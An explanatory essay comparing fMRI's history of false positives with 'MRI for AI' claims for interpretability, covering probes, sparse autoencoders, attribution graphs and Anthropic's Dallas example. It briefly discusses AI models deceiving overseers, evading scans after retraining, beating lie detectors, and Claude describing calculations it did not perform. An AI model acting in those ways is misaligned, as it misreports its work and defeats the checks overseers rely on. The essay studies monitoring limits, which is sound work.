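# Brain-Imaging Hype as a Precedent for "MRI for AI" Claims about Interpretability

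## How brain scanning works and how researchers look inside a neural network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows where the blood supply changes in the brain while a person does something, such as reading or tapping a finger. Researchers have used it since the early 1990s to link mental functions to places in the brain. In the newer field of interpretability, researchers try to explain the behaviour of artificial neural networks, such as those behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, from the computation inside them. They often borrow the vocabulary of scanning, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described the goal as an "MRI for AI". The comparison is awkward because, from about 2005 onwards, neuroscientists spent years working out how many published fMRI findings rested on weak statistics or on reading too much into a coloured map. Whether interpretability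 is open to the same mistakes depends on how each technique turns raw measurements into a labelled picture.

### One scanner, two kinds of image

An MRI scanner works on hydrogen nuclei, which are abundant in body tissue. A strong magnet lines them up, a brief radio pulse knocks them out of line, and a detector picks up the signal they give off as they settle back. How quickly they settle depends on what surrounds them. Structural MRI mostly uses a settling time that differs between tissues to produce a picture of anatomy, showing grey matter, white matter and any tumour. Hospital radiologists read this kind of scan. fMRI uses a different settling time, which small disturbances in the local magnetic field shorten. The scanner repeats the measurement every couple of seconds throughout the task, because a single fMRI image is of little interest to researchers compared with how the signal changes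 over time.

Hospitals use fMRI mainly to plan brain surgery. Before operating on a tumour, for example, the surgical team may ask the patient to move a hand or produce words in the scanner, to find the motor and language areas that the surgeon should avoid. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, call this the clinical standard for mapping brain function without surgery. Otherwise fMRI is mostly a research tool. Poldrack (2008), in *The role of fMRI in Cognitive Neuroscience*, counted more than 12,000 articles that mentioned it by the end of 2007, with another 30 to 40 appearing every week. Someone who hears "MRI" and pictures a doctor finding a tumour is thinking of structural MRI, while the pictures of brains with glowing spots come from fMRI.

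### From neurons to blood to signal

The scanner detects the state of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, but cannot detect neurons firing. Unlike haemoglobin that still carries oxygen, haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen distorts the magnetic field around it and makes the signal fade faster. In 1990, Seiji Ogawa and colleagues reported that the signal from animal brains varied with blood oxygenation. Researchers have since called it the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

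Active neurons burn more oxygen, so the blood near them briefly holds less of it. Within about two seconds, however, the vessels deliver far more fresh blood than the neurons need. Koc and colleagues put the rise in blood flow at 30 to 50 per cent and the rise in oxygen use at only 10 to 15 per cent. The surplus flushes out the deoxygenated haemoglobin, which raises the MRI signal, typically by 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of its resting level. The signal peaks four to six seconds after the neurons become active and takes 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline. Breathing, heartbeat and slight head movements can all produce changes that resemble this very small effect.

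Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, drew on experiments that recorded electrical activity and fMRI in monkeys at the same time to examine which kind of neural activity the blood response follows. He concluded that the signal reflects the input a region receives and the processing inside it more than the spikes it sends to other regions. The decisive evidence came from cases in which the blood response continued undiminished without any spiking. Inhibition also uses energy, so a stronger signal may come from neurons inhibiting one another.

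*BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) gives further reason for caution about inferring neural activity from the BOLD signal. The team scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic and other tasks, and estimated oxygen use in each small patch of cortex alongside the ordinary BOLD signal. Averaged over the regions where the signal rose during arithmetic, the results fit the textbook account well, with blood flow rising 6.5 per cent and oxygen use 3.1 per cent. But in about 40 per cent of the individual patches with a significant signal change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal. These patches seem to have met their needs mainly by extracting more or less oxygen from the blood, with little change in flow. The team calculated oxygen use from several MRI measurements, and such estimates are noisy for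 a single patch, so the 40 per cent figure may well change. The rule that more signal means more neural activity still looks decent for a region where the signal rises, but much less reliable for a single small patch or a region where the signal falls.

### Voxels, contrasts and the coloured map

Each patch is called a voxel, a small block of the scanned volume and the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Researchers compute their statistics on voxels. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* gives a voxel size of about 1.5 by 1.5 by 4 millimetres for the best machines of its day, roughly the size of a grain of rice, with some 150,000 voxels to a brain. Estimates of how many cells a voxel contains vary, partly because voxels differ in size. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* gives a figure of about a million brain cells, while Science News' *Trawling the brain* reports a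 calculation by Logothetis of around 5.5 million neurons. In either case, the scanner returns a single number for all of those cells at each moment.

To find where the brain handles written words, a researcher might show a volunteer in the scanner real words for 30 seconds, then strings of random letters for 30 seconds, and keep alternating. Both conditions involve looking at letters and staying awake, and the researcher hopes they differ only in reading. Subtracting one condition from the other should then cancel what they share and leave the places where reading makes a difference. Poldrack describes most fMRI work up to 2008 in these terms, and adds that the comparison is correlational, meaning that a region can respond during a task the brain could perform without it.

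The subtraction takes place inside a regression, which software fits separately at every voxel:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the signal from one voxel across the whole session. X holds the signal the researcher expects from each condition, which is the on-and-off timing of the blocks, smoothed and delayed to match the slow response of the blood. It also holds columns for nuisances such as head movement. The fitted weights β give the size of each condition's contribution at that voxel, and ε is what remains unexplained. The researcher then forms a *contrast*, here β for words minus β for random letters, and divides it by its standard error to get a t value. A large t value means that the difference between the conditions is big compared with the noise.

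*The coordinate-based meta-analysis of neuroimaging data* (2016) reports that a whole brain yields 100,000 or more t values for every contrast. To turn them into a picture, the researcher picks a threshold, colours the voxels that exceed it and leaves the rest blank. In the first decade of fMRI, a common rule was to keep voxels with a p-value below 0.001 if they formed a cluster of at least ten. Software then lays the coloured voxels over a structural MRI scan to show where they fall. In a typical example, *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) shows one person's t values for a contrast between audio and video over that person's own anatomy, with a threshold of 0.001 in each voxel.

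The colour on such a map represents statistical confidence that two conditions differ. It does not show how active the neurons were, so a blank area may contain many neurons that were highly and equally active in both conditions. In the technical sense, "brain activation" means only this detected difference.

The computer outputs a set of coordinates with t values. The researcher adds a name such as "the reading area," based on the design of the task and earlier findings about the same spot. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, pointed out in Science News that even words such as "activity" and "response" are deliberately vague in fMRI papers, because the method cannot determine what the neurons in a voxel are doing.

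### Network activations and the Dallas question

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. It processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns long lists of numbers, called *network activations*, into new lists. Some layers (attention layers) move information from one token's position to another's, and others (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) process the information at each position separately. Programmers don't write the rules for these calculations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a model learns its strategies during training, and that these strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word. A researcher who has the model can read every activation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but people can't interpret thousands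 of numbers per token without a way to sort them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person who hadn't memorized the answer would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might do something similar, or it might have stored the ending from a nearly identical sentence in its training data. Both would produce "Austin", so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

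### Probes

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from network activations. For the Dallas question one could collect a few hundred sentences that mention American cities, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to separate Texan cities from the rest. In its usual form it does very little arithmetic. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

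P(Texas) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not used to train it, which gives a classification for each sentence and an overall accuracy, perhaps 95 per cent. The category "Texas" comes from the researcher, who chose it at the start and wrote it into the training data. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about Texas, but not whether the model uses that information when it answers "Austin".

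Neuroscientists use the same method on voxels. Poldrack reviews several studies in which classifiers used the pattern of signal across many voxels to predict what kind of object a person was looking at.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts from the other end. The obvious place to search for meaning would be the single artificial neuron, but most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the usual explanation, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and therefore smears each concept across many of them. An SAE is a second, separate network that tries to undo the smearing. It rewrites the list of activations a as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

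a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the current input, and nearly all of the f's are zero. Training penalises both the gap between the sum and the true activations and the number and strength of the directions in use. Researchers call the resulting directions *features*, and many of them match something a person can recognise. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

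An SAE outputs a strength for each numbered feature but doesn't label what the feature represents. For the word "Dallas", it might give feature 20,417 a strength of 6.3 and a few dozen other features strengths above zero. To label feature 20,417, someone reads the passages where it is strongest, notices that they often mention Houston, the Alamo and the Rio Grande, and writes "Texas" next to it.

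For the Dallas study, Anthropic's team used a relative of the SAE called the *cross-layer transcoder*. An SAE re-expresses the activations at one point in the network. The transcoder reads the activations at one layer and learns to imitate what the MLPs in that layer and all later ones do with them, so that its features can replace the MLPs. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. In a small 18-layer test model, replacing the MLPs entirely with these features gave the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. For any one prompt, the team therefore adds correction terms to make up the difference, but does not interpret them.

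### Circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that, on the researchers' account, carries out a particular behaviour. Finding one means working out which features feed into which. Ameisen and colleagues do this by drawing an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly the features active on that prompt, and each arrow has a weight

A = (strength of the source feature) × (weight of its connection to the target)

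The method holds the attention patterns from the original run fixed. The input to any feature is then the sum of the arrows that point at it, and each arrow contributes a definite share. But fixing the patterns means the graph leaves out why the model moved information from one word's position to another's. The graph also starts out enormous, so software deletes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the answer. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can still remain.

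People then name the features by hand, group those that play similar roles, and draw one box for each group. In the Dallas graph, the boxes have labels such as "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" box feeds "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so the model appears to partly reason and partly remember.

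Grouping features takes a good deal of judgement. In another of the team's examples, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers merge them because only the initial D matters for that prompt. In a third, the "Michael Jordan" box includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The researchers kept it because it is relevant on that one prompt. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case they needed, and they considered human labels generally more reliable than those from their automatic system.

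Others have gone further with automation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies a similar method to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It has a second language model write four or five variants of the Dallas sentence with other places in it, as an aid to interpreting the features. (The "probes" of its title are these test sentences and have nothing to do with classifiers.)

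### Interventions

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the real one. They test it by *intervention*, changing an internal value in Claude 3.5 Haiku during a run and observing the output. They fixed their feature labels and groups beforehand, then suppressed one group at a time by forcing it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" also weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model output the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", it output answers that were not capitals. They also ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that stood for California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California", the model output "Sacramento".

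That answer is hard to explain without some internal step that represents the state. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the procedure holds the altered values fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the changes in nearby features. The authors acknowledge this and rely mainly on the changes in the model's final answer.

*ADAG* (2026), a system that labels groups of features automatically, gave a broadly similar result when it was used to test the Dallas question on a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, by altering one group at a time. Altering the group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent, as if it had identified the state but not gone on to the capital. Altering "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7 per cent, and much of the difference went to Oklahoma and Atlanta.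 Many other groups had plausible labels about other states and their capitals but barely affected the answer. Altering "western state capitals", for example, left "Austin" at 96.5 per cent. Because a label only describes what a group of features responds to, researchers had to alter the group to find out whether it affected the answer.

### The two workflows side by side

| Step | fMRI | Interpretability, in the Dallas example |
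|---|---|---|
| Signal | Change in blood oxygen during a task | Network activations while the model processes the sentence |
| Unit of analysis | Voxel | Feature (for a probe, all the activations at one layer) |
| Statistic | t value for the contrast between two conditions | Strength of each feature and its contribution to later ones (for a probe, accuracy on new examples) |
| Label | A mental process, which the researcher takes from the task and from earlier studies | A concept, which the researcher usually takes from the texts on which the feature is strongest |
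| Picture | Coloured voxels above a threshold, over an anatomical scan | Pruned graph of named boxes and arrows |

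## What "MRI for AI" claims and how the argument from precedent runs

The phrase "MRI for AI" comes from Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic and others had spent several years trying to create the analogue of a very accurate MRI, one that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". The goal had often felt distant to him, but recent work on features and circuits, including the Dallas example, had convinced him that it had a real chance of success. He worried about time because he thought extremely capable AI systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how they worked.

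### What Amodei promised

He had in mind a checkup that researchers would run on a state-of-the-art model. It would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, such as tendencies to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that let users bypass the model's safeguards. Developers would then correct the fault and scan again, much as a doctor orders an MRI, prescribes a drug and orders another MRI to check the treatment's progress.

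He said Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He calls that later state a true "MRI for AI", and he could win the bet even if Anthropic missed its 2027 goal.

The essay is much more careful than the slogan. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Its researchers had traced only a few circuits, by hand, out of what he expected to be millions. His evidence for diagnosis was a single exercise in which a "red team" planted a fault in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some used interpretability tools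 productively, though Amodei does not say how they would have done without them. He also opposed making scans compulsory, because the practice was so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

In a footnote, Amodei says he wants interpretability to serve as the test set for alignment, meaning for whether a model behaves and reasons as its developers intend. A test set is a batch of examples that researchers keep out of training, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned the underlying task. He therefore thinks developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on what the scan shows, since this would destroy the scan's independence. They should also avoid consulting it too often while training any one model,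 because each time they adjust the training in response to a scan, a little information about the test leaks into the training.

This does not fit the analogy of a doctor who scans, treats and scans again. Repeated rounds of scanning and retraining can favour a model whose fault remains but no longer shows up on the scan, whereas a tumour does not adapt to the scanner. The analogy also mixes two kinds of MRI. The doctor would normally make a diagnosis from a structural scan, but lying is an activity, so a scan for it would be more like fMRI. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a reply published the month after the essay, points out that MRI can show blood flow and the brain areas associated with certain tasks but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. A literal "MRI for AI" would therefore show much less than Amodei hopes for.

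### How the comparison spread

Journalists made the comparison before Amodei did. On 27 March 2025, when Anthropic released the research that included the Dallas study, Kahn, in Fortune's *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’* (2025), called the new tool "a bit like the fMRI scans neuroscientists use". Perrigo, covering the same release in Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, likened the tool to imaging which parts of a person's brain light up. Both journalists also reported limits. Kahn noted that the method only approximates the model, and that a human expert needs several hours to work out the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Anthropic itself compared the tool to a microscope at the time.

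People tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat the comparison. In January 2026 Futurism summarised an MIT Technology Review article on the same line of research and said the work resembles how doctors use MRIs to study brain activity, which conflates the radiologist's scan with the neuroscientist's. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), which presents a method for turning network activations into ordinary sentences, goes beyond the comparison to scanning. Its subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and it describes activations as encoding those thoughts, like neural activity in the human brain.

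In the most ambitious version, from autumn 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagined a near-perfect "brain scan" that runs all the time while a model is in use, to make sure that it is not deceiving anyone. He presented this in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* as a possible future and said the field is very far from it. He was responding to a claim by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, that most individual neurons in large language models have one main job. Cammarata also argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for the usual view that each neuron represents many concepts. Some people at OpenAI greeted this as a major moment in the history of science. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the work solid but wrote that the hype around it "got rather out of hand in some places". If Cammarata is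 right, neurons are easier to read than most researchers thought, but the field also spent years on a problem it had partly misunderstood.

### Four claims in one slogan

Someone who hears "MRI for AI" may take it to mean any of the following claims, each of which needs much more evidence than the one before.

1. We can see inside the model.
2. We can read what we see.
3. We can diagnose faults from it.
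4. A clean scan is a good reason to trust the model.

A network's raw activations are easy to see, but the published pictures leave a lot out. Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage Perrigo quotes, that its method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short, simple prompts.

To read the numbers, a researcher has to give them a meaning that also holds on text the researcher has not looked at. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* introduces the field as the science of "reading an AI's mind", then describes how the early confidence faded in 2024 and 2025. For example, a feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God.

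Diagnosis requires a known error rate, which researchers can only get by testing the scan on models whose faults they have established in some other way. It doesn't strictly require reading, because a probe could flag lies reliably even if nobody understood how the model produces them, just as a thermometer detects a fever without explaining it. Results so far are uneven. In *Did You Lie?*, lie detectors that use network activations did much worse on models trained to lie than on models merely prompted to lie.

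The large laboratories are nonetheless now putting their effort into diagnosis. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. His team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding out why a model misbehaved. Anthropic, whose chief executive wrote of an MRI that would "fully reveal" a model, has thus shifted its priorities from full understanding towards diagnosis.

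Trusting a model because a scan found no problems is the hardest of the four to justify, because it depends on what the scan misses. The blue teams in Amodei's exercise knew that there was something to find. A company deciding whether to release a model does not know this, and has to decide what it means that its researchers found nothing. Kahn's article includes a small example of the same inference. Claude sometimes claims to have worked through a calculation when it has answered an easy question almost instantly, and Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, said that the team's techniques "reveal no evidence at all" of the calculation. He may well be right about such a short task. But a method that captures only a fraction of the computation can also miss things that are there, and for a fault like hidden deception that would be the most dangerous kind of error.

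### The argument from precedent

Sceptics who bring up brain imaging are usually relying on an argument of this form:

1. Brain imaging produced vivid pictures, and people drew conclusions from them that went beyond the evidence.
2. The causes of this were identifiable.
3. Interpretability shares those causes.
4. Claims that interpretability can scan a model's mind therefore deserve the same discount.

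The closest published version of this argument is *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and standard statistics showed apparent brain activation. The paper lists what went wrong in fMRI, including missing statistical corrections, small samples and researchers inferring a mental process from an active region. It then reviews interpretability methods one by one and finds comparable problems, such as plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It calls for researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and check it against a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. It does not conclude that people should trust interpretability less across the board. It does warn that interpretability has a worse problem than fMRI, because a standard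 correction removes the salmon's false activation, but no correction of that kind helps when several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well.

The statement about brain imaging needs some care, because critics have overreached too. According to *Go Figure* (2025), a paper on how neuroscientists present their images, the point of the salmon study was simply that researchers who run a separate test at every voxel should adjust for the number of tests. People outside the field have nevertheless kept citing it as proof that fMRI in general is unreliable, and even neuroscientists frequently misquote it. Readers tend to remember the vivid image from before the adjustment and forget the one from after it.

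The argument from precedent depends mostly on the two cases having causes in common. Without shared causes, it would amount to expecting a new instrument to disappoint because an earlier one did, which would have counted equally against the telescope. AI Frontiers avoids this problem by arguing from interpretability's own record since 2015 instead of from brain imaging. It describes a series of methods that each caused excitement and, on its account, failed to last. That argument is more direct, although the author is also promoting a rival approach and calls the returns from a decade of work "roughly nonexistent", which is harsher than most critics would be. The argument from precedent is still useful because, if the causes are known, one can check for each of them separately and discount some claims more than others.

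| Failure pattern in brain imaging | What it tests in the argument | Claim most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | Shared causes: do the methods also find structure in a random network? | Seeing |
| Reverse inference, from an active region to a mental process | Shared causes: does an active feature show that the model is in the matching state? | Reading |
| Information that researchers can decode but the brain may not use | Shared causes: does the model use what a probe finds? | Reading |
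| Circular analysis, which uses the same data to choose a result and to confirm it | Shared causes: do researchers pick out the examples that fit? | Reading |
| Analytic flexibility, the range of defensible choices that can change a result | Shared causes: do different choices give different explanations of one network? | Reading |
| Poor test-retest reliability | Shared causes: does a repeated analysis give the same finding? | Diagnosing |
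| Brain images that make weak explanations more convincing | Vivid pictures: how much of the belief came from the picture? | Trusting |
| Reforms after the criticism | Identifiable causes: did results improve once researchers addressed them? | All four, through the size of the discount |

### Two standard objections

Interpretability researchers usually answer that networks, unlike brains, are fully accessible. Batson told Kahn that "we can just do all the experiments we want", and on that basis he expected researchers to know more about how models think than about how people think within a year or two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* grants that researchers can intervene anywhere in a network and build as many null models as they like. This is a strong answer to problems caused by fMRI's slow and indirect signal, but a much weaker one to problems caused by the analysis, because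 researchers with a perfect recording can still pick the examples that suit them or settle on one of several explanations that fit.

The other objection is that fMRI survived criticism of its methods and became a useful science. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* says fMRI transformed cognitive neuroscience. The magazine has also reported that for more than a decade, researchers have been able to predict accurately from brain activity what a person is seeing or hearing. If interpretability follows the same path, its claims should be discounted less as its methods improve, and anyone who dismissed the field today would be repeating the mistake of those who dismissed fMRI because of the dead salmon study.

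But researchers made fMRI useful by settling for less than the early pictures seemed to offer. The same article that praises fMRI also says it "isn't a mind-reading tool", and that a neuroscientist cannot look at a scan and know what the person was thinking. Its successes therefore support hopes of seeing and partly reading a network more than they support the idea of a scan that could show a model isn't deceptive. Those successes also took a long time. Researchers have had fMRI since the early 1990s, while Amodei is betting on a reliable diagnostic tool for AI in 5 to 10 years. He could still be right, because experiments on a neural network are much quicker and cheaper than experiments on people, but that is a reason to expect interpretability to depart from the precedent.

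## False positives: the dead salmon and the random network

A false positive is a result that shows an effect where none exists. fMRI researchers produced many of them, some by running too many tests and some by trusting software that underestimated the noise. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistakes, but they also face a harder problem, because a network that has learned nothing can still look meaningful.

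### The arithmetic of many tests

The usual guard against false positives is the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if no real difference exists. With the early fMRI threshold of 0.001, about one test in a thousand will pass on noise alone. That looked strict, being 50 times tighter than the usual 0.05, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out. But the probability of at least one false positive in n independent tests is

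1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a threshold of p = 0.001, the chance of at least one false positive reaches about 5 per cent after 52 independent tests. An fMRI scan has about 130,000 voxels, so testing each one would give an average of 130,000 × 0.001 = 130 false positives even if the task had no effect anywhere. The tests aren't independent, because signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. This makes the false positives come in clumps, but their average number is still 130.

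Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem and have two main ways to correct for it. One limits the *familywise error rate*, the probability of getting any false positives anywhere in the brain. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of about 0.0000004 for each voxel. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* calls this far too conservative for fMRI because it ignores the similarity between neighbouring voxels and therefore misses real effects. fMRI software therefore offers less strict versions that account for the smoothness of the image. The other approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass the threshold.

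### The salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a salmon to show what can happen without a correction. They presented the work, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, as a poster in 2009 and published it as a paper in 2010. The salmon was about 18 inches long and "was not alive at the time of scanning". The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. The photographs came in ten-second blocks separated by 12 seconds of rest, and the contrast was photographs minus rest. They later gave the same task to human volunteers.

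The team kept every voxel with a p-value below 0.001 that belonged to a group of at least three. This left a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. According to the 2009 poster, 16 of the 8,064 voxels searched were significant, when about eight would be expected by chance. An excess of that size is unremarkable when noise comes in clumps, and the team had also smoothed the images, as most fMRI researchers do, which spreads noise from each voxel into its neighbours. They then repeated the contrast with a correction for the familywise error rate and again with one for the false discovery rate, both set at 5 per cent. No voxels were significant under either correction, even when the team relaxed both limits to 25 per cent.

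Every major software package already offered these corrections, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues checked five journals, mostly for 2008, and found that between 60 and 75 per cent of the fMRI studies had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 studies had. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a later count in which 41 per cent of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. Bennett's team suspected that researchers did not want to put their results at risk.

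### When the correction itself is wrong

Researchers who did correct their results could still get false positives. The most popular correction works on clusters instead of single voxels. The researcher first picks a fairly lenient threshold to define the clusters. The software then estimates how large a cluster could arise from noise alone, and keeps only those that are larger. That estimate depends on assumptions about noise in brain scans. Twenty-five years after fMRI was invented, nobody had properly tested the common methods on real data.

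Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested how often brain-imaging analyses produce false positives, using scans of 499 healthy people lying at rest. They made up the timings of a task and analysed the scans as if the volunteers had performed it. They also split the volunteers into random groups and looked for differences between them. In either case, any significant result should be a false positive. They ran three million group analyses, using the three main software packages and another method for comparison. About 5 per cent of the analyses should have produced a significant result.

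Thomas Nichols summarised the result on his NISOx blog in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). When the team defined clusters with a threshold of 0.01, the familywise error rate was 50 per cent or more. With a threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but still almost always above 5 per cent. *Cluster failure* found that voxel-by-voxel corrections worked well and were, if anything, too cautious.

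The software assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off quickly with distance, along a bell curve, and that the image is equally smooth everywhere. In real scans the similarity extends much further and the smoothness varies, so noise produces larger clusters than the formula predicts. The comparison method, a permutation test, needs neither assumption. It shuffles the group labels many times and records how large a cluster appears by chance. The test gave the right error rate when the team compared two groups, but sometimes failed when they tested a single group.

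The paper also implied that the problem affected some 40,000 studies, its estimate of the entire fMRI literature, a claim its authors soon regretted. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016), a blog post, collected headlines such as one saying that a software bug could invalidate 15 years of brain research. Nichols then roughly estimated how many of the 40,000 papers were affected. He took 80 per cent to contain original data. Of those, 59 per cent corrected for multiple tests, 79 per cent of those used clusters, and 24 per cent of those had a threshold of 0.01 or more lenient, which leaves about 3,500 papers. He did not call all of these wrong either, because a strong effect survives a biased p-value. The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying that it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed.

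By the same calculation, some 13,000 papers with original data used no correction at all. The older mistake, which the salmon study demonstrated, was therefore probably much more common than the cluster problem that made the headlines. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) cautiously estimates that at least 10 per cent of 23,000 published studies used the worst cluster threshold.

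Critics questioned whether there is really "nothing to find" in resting people. One objection was that the team had used the same made-up timings for everyone, so people might have shared some real response at those moments. The team repeated the analysis with different timings for each person, and the error rates did not fall. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results also depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the scans. The original paper had left this setting at the default.

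But the critics had a point about the single-group tests. Scans from one of the three sites, Oulu in Finland, gave too many positives even with the permutation test, and the team traced this to physiological artefacts that were similar from person to person. The error rate fell to 5 per cent only after they trained a classifier to remove these artefacts and tested for changes in both directions. Some of the "false" clusters had therefore reflected a real, repeatable signal unrelated to any task, as is usually the case with false positives in neural networks.

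### Saliency maps from networks that know nothing

Multiple comparisons are a problem for networks too, and networks can involve more of them than brain scans. If someone tested the 30 million features of Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku and kept those that differed between honest and dishonest answers at p < 0.001, they should expect about 30,000 false positives. A standard correction would deal with these, as it did with the salmon.

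A saliency map is a heat map laid over a photograph to show which pixels mattered most to a network's classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that such a map must depend on what the network has learned. For a simple model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different explanation. The researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels.

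According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the popular methods Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Such maps must come mostly from the photograph itself. If a map showed the outline of a bird, a network with random weights would have produced much the same picture, so the outline would not be evidence that the network had recognised the bird, though a viewer would naturally assume that it had.

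A random network is a useful comparison, but later work made the verdict less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passes, for example, on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how researchers randomise the weights.

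### Probes that succeed on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the same idea to a language model. Its opening demonstration uses BERT, an older model from Google, with every weight set at random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the network's activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some directions did, at p < 0.05. To copy the salmon demonstration, the researchers deliberately made no correction for multiple comparisons, and they expect that a correction would remove these correlations.

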